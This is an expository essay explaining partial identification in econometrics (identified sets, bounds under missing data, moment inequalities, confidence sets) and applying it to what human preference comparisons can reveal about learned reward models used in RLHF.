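# Partial identification in econometrics and what it implies for uncertainty about learned reward models

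## How reward models are learned, and what it means for data to identify a parameter

Partial identification is a field within econometrics, the branch of economics concerned with what data can establish about quantities that nobody observes directly. A parameter is partially identified when even unlimited data would only narrow it to a set of values. An early example is from 1934, when the economist Ragnar Frisch published bounds on the slope of a regression line whose explanatory variable is measured with error. Partial identification became a systematic research programme only after 1989, largely through the work of Charles Manski. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) surveys the three decades that followed.

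A reward model is a function, fitted to human feedback, that scores a response to a prompt. Developers of large language models use reward models to train systems such as ChatGPT to give answers that people prefer. Human raters only choose between responses, so the developer has to infer the scores from their choices. We can then ask, as econometricians have long asked of market data, how many different answers fit the same observations and what a decision maker should do if there are several.

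### From comparisons to a policy

Reward models became prominent through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses score well on the reward model. RLHF is now one part of post-training, which follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Post-training also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

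Raters compare responses because writing down a correct answer or scoring a response is harder. Tone, politeness and harmlessness rarely have one correct answer. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that a person cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph of text but can reliably say which of two paragraphs is better.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, notes that this was true at its last update, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater prefers the second answer. This comparison enters the training data as a triple of the prompt $x$, the winning response $y_w$ and the losing response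 $y_l$. The triple does not show how much better the winner was, or whether the rater valued its accuracy or its caution.

To get from such triples to scores, the developer needs a rater model, an assumed link between the rater's true reward and the feedback given. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response is the logistic function of the reward difference:

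$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means the rater prefers $y_1$. The probability that the rater prefers $y_1$ is 50% when the two rewards are equal, 73% when the reward of $y_1$ is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3.

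Economists know this formula as the logit model. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain its derivation in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. Suppose a rater perceives each response's reward plus a random disturbance and picks the response with the larger total. If the disturbances are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right), the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Bradley–Terry model. Researchers used models of this kind to study people's choice of urban transport decades before anyone applied them to chatbots.

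Fitting the reward model then means choosing its parameters $\phi$ to make the observed choices as probable as possible. With $n$ comparisons, the developer minimises the logistic loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r_\phi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

A comparison adds about 0.05 to the sum if the winner outscores the loser by 3, 0.69 if their scores are equal, and 3.05 if the loser outscores the winner by 3. In practice, $r_\phi$ is usually a pretrained language model whose final output layer has been replaced by one that produces a single number. If the developer trains only that last layer, fitting $r_\phi$ is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' internal features. A model such as LLaMA 7B has 4,096 of these features.

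The last step turns the reward model into a training target for a policy, a rule giving the probability of each response to each prompt. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r_\phi(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy being trained, and $\rho$ for the distribution of prompts. The first term inside the brackets is the average score of the policy's responses. In the second term, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the base policy, normally the language model as it stood before this step. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over responses from $\pi$, of the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The positive number $\beta$ is the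 weight of the penalty for departing from the base policy. (Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write this weight as $1/\beta$, so a large $\beta$ there means a weak penalty.) The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those that raters compared. Without it, the policy can drift towards responses that score well because of the reward model's errors.

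The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ sum to one. Rawat works through a toy case in which the "prompt" is an engine's mileage and the two "responses" are to keep the engine or replace it. At low mileage, keeping has a reward of 1 and replacing has a reward of −0.5, and the base policy keeps the engine 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy keeps it 97% of the time.

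### Sampling error and identification

Fitted scores can be wrong simply because the developer has too few comparisons. If two responses have true rewards that differ by 1 and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, 100 independent comparisons of the pair give an estimate of the difference with a standard error of about 0.23, and 10,000 comparisons reduce that to about 0.023. Liu and colleagues show more generally that, under suitable conditions, the estimation error in Bradley–Terry scores shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

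Some ignorance does not shrink. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, drew the distinction with a market for one good. In each period the price $p$ and quantity $q$ lie where a demand line crosses a supply line:

$$q+\alpha p+\varepsilon = u \;\;\text{(demand)}, \qquad q+\gamma p+\eta = v \;\;\text{(supply)}.$$

The slopes $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ stay fixed, while the unobserved shocks $u$ and $v$ shift the lines up and down. An analyst sees only the points where the lines cross, and demand and supply lines with other slopes fit those points just as well. Koopmans imagined a prankster who knows the true equations, adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation, and presents the mixture as the demand equation. Every observation satisfies the mixture, and as long as the slopes keep the expected signs, an analyst cannot detect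 the substitution with any amount of data.

Now suppose that rainfall affects supply and that the analyst assumes it does not appear in the demand equation. Mixing some of the supply equation into the demand equation would add rainfall to it, which contradicts the assumption, so a large enough sample reveals the demand line. (If rainfall has no effect on supply, the demand line remains ambiguous.) The supply line is still undetermined because some of the demand equation can be mixed into it. More observations of price and quantity alone would not have identified the demand line. The analyst needed a new variable and an assumption about which equation it belongs in.

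Koopmans isolated the problem of identification by supposing that the analyst already knows the full probability distribution of the observations, a limit "approachable but not attainable" in practice. If the analyst still cannot determine a parameter, the problem is one of identification. Halpern and colleagues take the same limit for reward learning by replacing the finite dataset with the true share of raters who prefer one response to the other in each pair.

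### The identified set

The maintained assumptions are what the analyst assumes, rather than learns, about how the data arose. Write $\theta$ for the parameter of interest and $h$ for everything else about the data's origin that the assumptions leave open. The assumptions fix the permitted values $\Theta$ and $H$ of each, and they fix the distribution of data $P_{\theta,h}$ that each combination produces. If the actual distribution is $P$, the identified set is

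$$\Theta_I(P) = \{\theta \in \Theta : P_{\theta,h} = P \ \text{for some } h \in H\}.$$

The identified set contains all parameter values consistent with the maintained assumptions and the full distribution of the data. In the market without rainfall, $\theta$ might be the slope of demand, and $h$ would cover the slope of supply, the two intercepts and the distribution of the shocks. The identified set is every downward slope, because the analyst assumed that demand slopes downward and the data don't narrow the set any further.

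Two parameter values are observationally equivalent when they can produce the same distribution of data. For rewards, this means that they imply the same distribution of feedback. A parameter is point identified when its identified set has only one member. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) defines a parameter as partially identified when the set is smaller than the logical range of possibilities but larger than a single point. Molinari calls the identified set the "sharp identification region", and papers on reward learning often call it the feasible set.

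Sharp bounds contain every value consistent with the data and the assumptions, and no others. Looser bounds are still correct if they contain the whole identified set, even though they also include values that a fuller use of the evidence would exclude. They are often easier to work out, and sometimes they are enough. For example, an analyst who only wants to know whether a job-training scheme does harm can stop once the bounds on its effect contain only positive values.

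Adding an assumption can remove members from the identified set but never add any, which makes strong assumptions tempting. In 2003, Manski named the drawback the law of decreasing credibility: ["the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of ..."].

When some people do not answer a survey, an analyst who assumes nothing about them can report only a range for the population average. A larger sample does not solve this problem, because doubling the sample also roughly doubles the number of missing answers. The analyst can report a single number by assuming that nonresponse is unrelated to the answers people would have given, but Manski considers this assumption rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments.

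The law is mainly a caution, since Manski treats credibility as subjective and ranks it without offering a scale. The ranking is clear when one set of assumptions contains another, because the assumptions in the larger set cannot be more likely to all be true than those in the smaller one. The law does not rank two unrelated assumptions. Sometimes no parameter value fits both the assumptions and the distribution of the data, in which case the identified set is empty and at least one assumption is false. But some assumptions are compatible with any data, and an analyst can defend those only by argument.

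### A constant that no comparison can reveal

Reward models have an identification problem even when every rater follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Take any reward $r$ and add an amount $f(x)$ to the score of every response to prompt $x$. The amount may differ from prompt to prompt. For any two responses to the same prompt,

$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_1)+f(x)]-[r(x,y_2)+f(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big).$$

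The constant cancels, so the old and new rewards imply the same probability for every possible comparison. They are therefore observationally equivalent, and no number of comparisons can reveal $f(x)$.

In a numerical example with an engine, Rawat computes the optimal policy from known rewards, then works backwards from that policy to a set of rewards that would explain it.

| Mileage | Response | Original reward | Recovered reward |
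|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

The recovered rewards preserve the gap between keeping and replacing the engine within each mileage grade, at 1.5 and 0.7, but they don't preserve the reward levels. Keeping the engine originally had a higher reward at low mileage than at high mileage, and the recovered rewards reverse this order. A developer who used the recovered scores to judge which prompt had received the better response would be relying on information that the comparisons never contained.

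Developers usually set the constant by convention. Zeng and colleagues note that a unique best-fitting reward exists if the reward of some reference response is treated as known. Another common convention makes the scores average zero for each prompt. Neither convention adds information about raters. The arbitrary constant does not harm policy training, because Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that rewards differing only by $f(x)$ lead to the same optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective. In the solution above, the change in $Z(x)$ cancels the constant.

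Other gaps are harder to dismiss. Rawat describes the learned reward as "partially identified" partly because comparisons determine reward differences only among responses that have a positive probability of appearing in them, a set called the support. A policy in training may well produce responses outside the support.

Researchers respond to the remaining ambiguity in four main ways. Some add assumptions until only one reward fits the feedback. Others argue that the rewards that fit the feedback often have the same optimal policy, which would make the choice among them unimportant. A third group keeps every candidate reward and chooses a policy that guards against the worst case. Bayesian researchers assign probabilities to the candidates and choose the policy that does best on average.

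How far the econometric framework applies is also disputed, because it usually assumes a fixed source of data. In reward learning, the learner often chooses which responses raters compare, and so affects what the data can identify. Taking part in training may also change raters' preferences, in which case the reward changes while developers are trying to learn it.

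## How econometricians derive, estimate and report an identified set

### From mismeasured variables to missing answers

Frisch's bounds of 1934 concern a regression with two variables. Suppose that $x_1^* = b\,x_2^*$ with a positive slope $b$, but an analyst observes only $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are the true values plus measurement errors. Frisch assumed that the errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the true values. The covariance of the observed variables is then $b\,\mathrm{var}(x_2^*)$. Measurement error inflates the variance of $x_2$, so dividing the covariance by that variance gives a number no larger than $b$. It also inflates the variance of $x_1$, so dividing that variance by the covariance gives a number no smaller than $b$. Therefore

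$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(x_1,x_2)}{\mathrm{var}(x_2)} \;\le\; b \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{var}(x_1)}{\mathrm{cov}(x_1,x_2)}.$$

If both observed variables have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5, the slope lies between 0.5 and 2. Frisch called this interval the "possibility set" and argued that the data could not rule out any value in it. Tamer (2010), in *Partial Identification in Econometrics*, notes that economists now usually deal with measurement error by finding another variable that identifies the slope. He suspects they do this because they want a single answer, not because they find the extra assumption more believable than Frisch's.

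In 1944, Jacob Marschak and William Andrews used economic theory to bound a production function, which relates a firm's output to its inputs. They assumed that firms maximise profits, and narrowed the bounds with further assumptions, such as that the best firm is between four and five times as good as the worst. Economists made little use of either paper before Manski's work on missing outcomes.

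Molinari retells the example from Manski's 1989 paper, in which a researcher interviews a sample of homeless people to learn how likely they are to have a home six months later. The researcher can find only some of them again, and whether someone can be found may well depend on whether that person now has a home. Manski asked what the researcher could conclude without assuming that the people who weren't found resemble those who were.

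### Comparisons that raters skip

Reward learning has the same problem when raters skip comparisons. Suppose a developer shows the same two responses, A and B, to a large number of raters. Of these raters, 20% skip the comparison, and 60% of the rest prefer A. Let $y=1$ if a rater would choose A when made to choose, and let $z=1$ if the rater answers. By the law of total probability,

$$P(y=1) = P(y=1\mid z=1)\,P(z=1) + P(y=1\mid z=0)\,P(z=0).$$

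The developer can learn every term on the right except $q = P(y=1\mid z=0)$, the share of skippers who would have chosen A. A's true win rate is $0.6\times 0.8 + 0.2q = 0.48 + 0.2q$. Since $q$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the win rate lies in the interval [0.48, 0.68]. The bounds are sharp because every value in the interval corresponds to some possible $q$. The interval's width always equals the share of raters who skip.

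If the Bradley–Terry model describes all the raters, including those who skip, the reward gap between A and B is the logarithm of the odds that A wins. The gap therefore lies between about −0.08 and 0.75, so the developer does not know which response has the higher reward. A has the higher reward if more than 10% of the skippers would have chosen it. A developer who drops the skipped comparisons and fits the reward model to the others would estimate a gap of 0.41, and the estimate would not show that any comparisons were missing.

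Manski starts with the interval that needs no assumption about the missing answers, then adds assumptions and reports how much each one narrows the interval.

| Assumption about the skippers | A's win rate | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 to 0.68 | −0.08 to 0.75 |
| They favour A no more often than the other raters do | 0.48 to 0.60 | −0.08 to 0.41 |
| Between 40% and 60% of them favour A | 0.56 to 0.60 | 0.24 to 0.41 |
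| They favour A exactly as often as the other raters do | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The sign of the gap becomes known only in the third row. That row's assumption is reasonable if raters skip mainly because the two responses seem equally good. It is a poor one if A is long and raters who dislike long answers give up before choosing. The data can't be used to check the assumption, since all four rows fit them equally well. The developer would have to find out why raters skip, or pay a random sample of the skippers to answer.

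Other assumptions make additional data useful. Suppose the developer randomly assigns raters to one of two page layouts and assumes that the layout affects who skips but not which response a rater prefers. Raters with the first layout behave as before, so their answers put the win rate in [0.48, 0.68]. With the second layout, the skip rate is still 20%, but 70% of the remaining raters choose A, which gives [0.56, 0.76]. The true win rate is the same in both groups, so it must lie where the intervals overlap, between 0.56 and 0.68, and A has the higher reward. Molinari calls these intersection bounds. Manski introduced the approach in 1990 to study treatment effects, where half the outcomes are always missing because nobody can observe how a treated patient would have fared untreated.

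Even with missing data, sharp bounds are easy to get wrong. In one of Molinari's examples, an outcome lies between 0 and 3, a third of the outcomes are missing, and the observed ones are spread evenly over the range. An analyst could bound the share of outcomes below each possible cutoff and accept any distribution that satisfies all these bounds. Each bound is sharp for its own cutoff, but together they admit distributions that the data exclude. One such distribution puts only one ninth of all outcomes between 1 and 2, although the observed outcomes in that interval already make up two ninths.

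### Moment inequalities

The bound on skipped comparisons can also take the form of two inequalities about averages. Let $a=1$ if a rater chooses A and $s=1$ if the rater skips, with both equal to zero otherwise, and let $p$ be A's true win rate. Then

$$E[\,p-a\,]\ge 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad E[\,a+s-p\,]\ge 0.$$

These are moment inequalities. *Moment Inequalities and Partial Identification in Industrial Organization* (Kline, Pakes and Tamer, 2021) uses a general form in which a model implies that $E[m(W,\theta)]\ge 0$ at the true parameter, where $W$ is an observation and $m$ is a known function. If these inequalities express everything the model implies, the identified set consists of every $\theta$ that satisfies them.

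Economists find this form useful because their theories often restrict behaviour without predicting it exactly. Philip Haile and Tamer studied auctions in which bidders call out rising prices. They assumed only that people do not bid more than an item is worth to them and do not let a rival win at a price they would be willing to beat. A bidder's highest bid is then a lower bound on the item's value to that bidder, and the winning price plus the minimum increment is an upper bound for each losing bidder. Haile and Tamer used these bounds to study the reserve price in US Forest Service timber auctions without specifying a bidding strategy.

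The standard example of moment inequalities is a game in which firms decide whether to enter a market. Ho and Rosen (2015), in *Partial Identification in Applied Research*, describe a study of airlines by Federico Ciliberto and Tamer, in which each market is a route between two cities. An airline flies a route if it expects to make a profit, given which rivals also fly it. Some routes can support either of two airlines but not both. The game then has two equilibria, one with each airline alone on the route, and the theory does not predict which will occur.

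A small numerical version shows how inequalities follow from this. Suppose that a firm on its own in a market would make a profit somewhere between −1 and 1 million dollars, with every value equally likely and the two firms' profits independent. If both enter, competition costs firm 1 an amount $d_1$ and firm 2 an amount $d_2$, each between 0 and 1 million. Then

$$P(\text{both enter})=\frac{(1-d_1)(1-d_2)}{4}, \qquad \frac{1+(1-d_1)d_2}{4}\;\le\; P(\text{only firm 1 enters})\;\le\;\frac{1+d_2}{4}.$$

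The lower bound is the share of markets where entry by firm 1 alone is the only equilibrium. The upper bound adds the share of markets that could support either firm, which is $d_1d_2/4$.

Suppose that out of every 320 markets, 80 have neither firm, 20 have both, and each firm is alone in 110. The first equation gives $(1-d_1)(1-d_2)=0.25$, and the inequalities require $d_2\ge 0.375$ and $(1-d_1)d_2\le 0.375$, so competition costs each firm between 0.375 and 0.6 million dollars. The identified set is a curve, not the whole square of cost pairs in that range, because a higher cost to one firm implies a lower cost to the other.

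If a market could support either firm and an analyst assumes that each is equally likely to get it, the analyst would conclude that both costs are exactly 0.5 million. Researchers long used assumptions of this kind, such as a fixed probability for each equilibrium or a fixed order in which firms move. Ho and Rosen observe that these can be ad hoc and unrealistic. Tamer finds it hard to imagine any future dataset that would reveal how firms arrive at one equilibrium rather than another.

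### Random sets

In both the skipped comparisons and the entry game, the analyst has a set of possible outcomes where an ordinary model would have one. A rater who skips might have chosen A or B, and a market that could support either firm has two equilibria. A random set is a set whose contents depend on chance, as a random variable's value does. Molinari uses the theory of random sets as a common framework for problems that econometricians used to solve case by case.

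The central result is a theorem that Zvi Artstein published in 1983. Let $Y$ be the random set of possible outcomes. A probability distribution for the true outcome $y$ is compatible with $Y$ if and only if, for every collection of outcomes $K$ (strictly, every compact one),

$$P(y\in K)\;\ge\;P(Y\subseteq K).$$

In words, the outcome must fall in $K$ at least as often as $K$ contains the whole random set. With skipped comparisons, the random set is {A} with probability 0.48, {B} with probability 0.32 and {A, B} with probability 0.20. Setting $K$ to {A} shows that A's win rate is at least 0.48. Setting it to {B} shows that B's is at least 0.32, so A's is at most 0.68, which gives the interval [0.48, 0.68] again.

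In the entry game, the collection "only firm 1 enters" gives the lower bound on how often firm 1 alone enters, and "only firm 2 enters" leads to the upper bound. The theorem also supplies the inequality missing from Molinari's example with outcomes between 0 and 3, where the analyst had checked only collections of the form "below some cutoff". Setting $K$ to the interval from 1 to 2 gives that inequality, which excludes the impossible distribution.

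### Estimation and confidence sets

When the ends of an interval have simple formulas, econometricians estimate them by replacing the true probabilities with the shares in the sample. For more complicated sets, they use a criterion function, which adds up the squared amounts by which a parameter value violates the inequalities. In the full population, this function is zero for values in the identified set and positive for all others. In a sample, chance can make a true inequality appear slightly violated, so the analyst keeps every value whose criterion is below a small cutoff. Tamer notes that the theory guarantees good estimates in very large samples but gives little practical guidance on choosing the cutoff.

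A confidence set then allows for sampling error. Early methods aimed to cover the whole identified set with, say, 95% probability. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, proposed covering the true value with that probability instead. Their interval is shorter because the true value can be close to only one end of the identified set, unless the set is very narrow. If the true value is close to the upper end, the estimated lower end is very unlikely to lie above it. The analyst can therefore allow a 5% error at each end and extend the estimated interval by 1.645 standard errors in each direction, rather than the 1.96 needed to cover the whole set.

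Suppose that 1,000 raters see the comparison and the sample shares equal the true ones. The standard errors of the lower and upper bounds are then about 0.016 and 0.015. The 95% confidence interval is about [0.454, 0.704] for A's true win rate and [0.449, 0.709] for the whole identified set. With 100,000 raters, the interval for the true win rate narrows to [0.477, 0.682]. The extra data reduces the width due to sampling error from about 0.05 to 0.005, but the identified set is still 0.20 wide. The corresponding intervals for the reward gap are [−0.18, 0.87] with 1,000 raters and [−0.09, 0.76] with 100,000.

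The developer would do better to reduce skipping. If only 10% of raters skipped and 60% of the rest still preferred A, the identified set would be [0.54, 0.64]. The confidence interval from 1,000 raters would then be about [0.514, 0.665], which is enough to show that A has the higher reward. When 20% of raters skip, even 100,000 raters are not enough to show this.

The factor of 1.645 causes trouble when hardly anyone skips. The two ends of the identified set are then so close that the true value is near both, and the interval can miss it on either side. For any fixed share of skippers, coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows. But for any given sample size, there is a share small enough to bring coverage down to nearly 90%. Imbens and Manski solve this by using a factor $C$ that depends on the estimated width $\hat\Delta$ of the identified set:

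$$\Phi\!\left(C+\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\hat\Delta}{\hat\sigma}\right)-\Phi(-C)=0.95.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, $N$ is the sample size, and $\hat\sigma$ is $\sqrt N$ times the larger of the two ends' standard errors. With 1,000 raters, $C$ is 1.645 if 20% of them skip, about 1.74 if 1% skip, and 1.96 if nobody does. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that their general result depends on a hidden assumption that the analyst can estimate the width unusually precisely when it is close to zero. The assumption holds for missing data, since a sample in which almost nobody skips gives a very precise estimate of the skip rate, but it may fail in other problems.

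Sometimes it is better to report the longer interval, which covers the whole set. Molinari cites Marc Henry and Alexei Onatski, who argue that policymakers who want to guard against error may prefer it. A developer who chooses by maximin, for example, relies on the worst member of the set, which the shorter interval is more likely to leave out. Sometimes there is also no single true value to cover. When surveys let people state the chance of a future event as a range, many do, and their beliefs may be no more exact than that.

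### When the assumptions are wrong

The bound of [0.48, 0.68] on A's win rate assumes nothing about the skippers, so no mistake about them can invalidate it, though the interval for the reward gap still depends on the Bradley–Terry model. Narrower bounds are riskier because they require assumptions that may be false. In the example with two page layouts, the developer assumed that the layout does not change which response raters prefer. Suppose instead that the second layout makes A look more attractive. If 20% of the raters there skip and 90% of the rest choose A, the second interval is [0.72, 0.92], which does not overlap with [0.48, 0.68]. The identified set is then empty, and the developer learns that the assumption was wrong.

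A slightly weaker effect is more dangerous. If 84% choose A under the second layout, its interval is [0.672, 0.872], and the two intervals share only the values from 0.672 to 0.68. The developer appears to have measured the win rate to within a percentage point, but the two groups' results nearly contradict each other. Molinari attributes this warning to Maria Ponomareva and Tamer, who found that a false assumption can make an identified set misleadingly narrow. Confidence sets can shrink for the same reason.

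Econometricians can only partly address this problem. They can reject a model when its confidence set is empty, and more powerful tests exist, but a test may miss a moderate error, which is when the narrow set misleads. An ordinary regression still has a clear meaning when the true relationship is not a straight line, because it estimates the best straight-line approximation. Molinari describes finding a similar interpretation for identified sets as an open problem. Matthew Masten and Alexandre Poirier propose relaxing the failed assumption until the set is no longer empty. In the 90% case, the developer would have to allow the layout to change the win rate by at least 0.04, and could then report the results under that weaker assumption.

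Tamer recommends measuring violations of the inequalities relative to the smallest violation that any parameter value achieves, so that the confidence set is never empty. An analyst who follows this advice can no longer treat an empty set as a sign that the assumptions may be wrong, and has to test them separately.

### Sets with many dimensions

Intervals are easy to compute, but sets of parameter vectors often are not. Molinari writes that the task can be extremely hard with even eight or ten parameters if the set is not convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its members can pass outside it. Ciliberto and Tamer's airline model had six competitors, about 20 parameters and tens of thousands of inequalities. They randomly searched many candidate values and kept those that passed the test.

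Sharp sets can require many more inequalities than looser ones. In a game with four players of two types, a direct use of Artstein's theorem gives 512 inequalities for each combination of market characteristics, though 26 are enough because the rest are redundant. Ciliberto and Tamer's looser bounds would use 18. In *Recent Developments in Partial Identification*, Kline and Tamer (2022) advise researchers not to choose their assumptions just to get sharp bounds. They argue that looser bounds under assumptions close to what a researcher believes may be better than sharp bounds under other assumptions.

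Often the analyst needs only one number, such as the reward gap between two responses, and can look for its largest and smallest values over the identified set. Deriving an interval for that number from a confidence set for all the parameters makes the interval wider than necessary. In Molinari's example, a regression has ten independently estimated coefficients. A 95% interval for one coefficient extends 1.96 standard errors each way, but the interval implied by a joint confidence set for all ten extends 4.28. The same calculation for the 4,096 weights in the last layer of a reward model gives about 65 standard errors. Econometricians have therefore developed methods that target a single component directly, though these can also involve difficult optimisation problems.

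*Debiased Inference for Bounding Wage Inequality with Many Controls* (2026) develops estimates and confidence sets for moment inequalities that contain other unknown quantities, which machine learning can estimate in a first stage. When raters skip some comparisons, one such quantity could be the probability that a rater answers, given a long list of the rater's characteristics. The method limits the effect of first-stage errors on the estimated set. However, its coverage guarantee holds for each data distribution separately, the weakness that Imbens and Manski corrected in the simple case. The theory also assumes that the number of inequalities stays fixed as the sample grows.

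### The complaint that bounds are too wide

In a 1965 review, the economist Marc Nerlove called the lack of unique estimates a "fundamental defect" of Marschak and Andrews's work. Many empirical economists have felt the same way, since they want to advise on decisions and a range of answers seems of little help. The complaint seems justified for some bounds, such as those on a treatment's average effect. Without further assumptions, these bounds always include zero, so the data alone never show whether the treatment helps or harms.

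Election polls are an extreme case. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, examine a summer 2024 poll by the *New York Times* and Siena College. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and reached 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among respondents who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% chose Donald Trump, and the pollsters reported a margin of sampling error of 2.8 percentage points. If nothing is known about the people who did not respond, Trump's true share could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 99.4%.

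Dominitz and Manski propose that pollsters report the midpoint of the interval, because it minimises the largest possible error. They would also replace the margin of sampling error with a total margin of error that includes nonresponse. For this poll, the midpoint is 50.1% and their formula gives a total margin of about 49 points. In the example with skipped comparisons, the midpoint is 0.58. Even with unlimited data, it could be off by as much as 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the conventional estimate of 0.60.

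A margin of 49 points is far too wide as a forecast, since national polls usually miss by only a few points. Pollsters could use that record to defend a tighter assumption about nonrespondents, but the resulting margin would probably still be wider than 2.8 points. Developers of reward models have no such record, because nothing comparable to an election later shows what the skippers would have chosen.

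Manski's reply to the complaint follows from his law of decreasing credibility. He argues that researchers have an incentive to make stronger assumptions than they can defend, because the public and the scientific community reward definite findings. He calls this temptation "the lure of incredible certitude". It can lead to dueling certitudes, his term for contradictory predictions that researchers make under different assumptions. For example, one developer could assume that skippers resemble other raters and report a reward gap of 0.41, while another assumes that they would all have chosen B and reports −0.08. Both values are in the interval from −0.08 to 0.75, so the developers can agree on the data and still disagree about how the skippers would have chosen.

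Tamer adds that even a point-identified parameter comes with a confidence interval, so empirical economists already work with ranges. Bounds can also be informative without any assumption about missing values. Richard Blundell and colleagues found this for wages in the United Kingdom, where the wages that people without jobs would earn are not observed. By adding some assumptions from economic theory, they showed that women's wages had risen relative to men's.

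These replies are convincing about what researchers should report, but a developer deciding whether to train a policy to prefer A or B still needs a decision rule such as minimax regret or a set of probabilities over the candidate rewards. Researchers also have no agreed point at which to stop weakening assumptions. Tamer accepts that nobody can guard against every plausible model, and suggests relaxing the assumptions that are most controversial and hardest to test.

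## Which rewards fit the same feedback when the rater model is right

When the rater model is correct and the developer has unlimited data, the shape of the identified set depends on whether raters choose between responses, choose between longer sequences of behaviour, or demonstrate a task themselves.

### Bradley–Terry comparisons

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a choice equal the reward difference, so if 73% of raters prefer one response to another, its reward is about 1 higher. If 73% prefer response A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the developer can infer that A's reward is about 2 higher than C's, even if no rater compares A with C.

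Without such a chain, the difference stays unknown. Suppose raters compare A with B and C with D, but never across the two pairs. Adding 5 to the scores of both C and D changes no choice probability, so this prompt has two free constants instead of one. *ResponseRank* (2025) applies the same reasoning to whole domains. If raters only compare poems with other poems, their choices do not show how a poem ranks against another kind of text.

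Loops of comparisons make the model testable. In the example with A, B and C, the model implies that 88% of raters prefer A to C. If only 60% do, no reward fits all three results, and the identified set is empty. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the general condition that scores exist only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop. Passing the test does not prove that the scores measure what raters value on reflection, because data with a steady bias towards familiar formats also pass.

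The Bradley–Terry model sets even the unit of reward by assumption, because it fixes the spread of the random disturbance in raters' judgements. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses a similar model in which the spread can differ between responses. In that model, doubling every reward and every spread leaves all choice probabilities unchanged.

### Responses that nobody compared

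In these examples, each response had its own score, but a reward model computes every score with one network. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the classical identification results do not directly cover this case. If the network can produce any pattern of scores, comparisons still provide no information about the scores of responses outside the support. A more restrictive formula can make the comparisons informative about those responses too.

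Suppose a response's reward is $w_1$ times its accuracy plus $w_2$ times its brevity, and raters make three comparisons, perhaps on different prompts.

| Comparison | Winner's advantage in accuracy | Winner's advantage in brevity | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $w_1$ |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | $2w_1-w_2$ |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | $-w_1+2w_2$ |

If 73% of raters choose the winner each time, every reward difference is 1. Comparisons 2 and 3 then imply that both weights equal 1, and comparison 1 is consistent with those weights. The developer can use them to score any response whose accuracy and brevity can be measured, even if no rater has seen anything like it.

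This works because the advantages in comparisons 2 and 3 point in different directions. Advantages of (2, −1) and (4, −2) would not be enough, since the second pair is twice the first. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual condition for identifying a linear Bradley–Terry reward, which is that the feature differences must span the whole feature space. A reward model with 4,096 weights in its last layer needs at least 4,096 linearly independent differences.

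When this condition holds, the formula also removes the free constant for each prompt, because any change to the weights would alter at least one of the compared differences. This extra knowledge comes from the formula rather than from the raters. If the true reward also depends on warmth, and warmth never varied in the comparisons, the scores can be wrong outside the support even though they fit every comparison.

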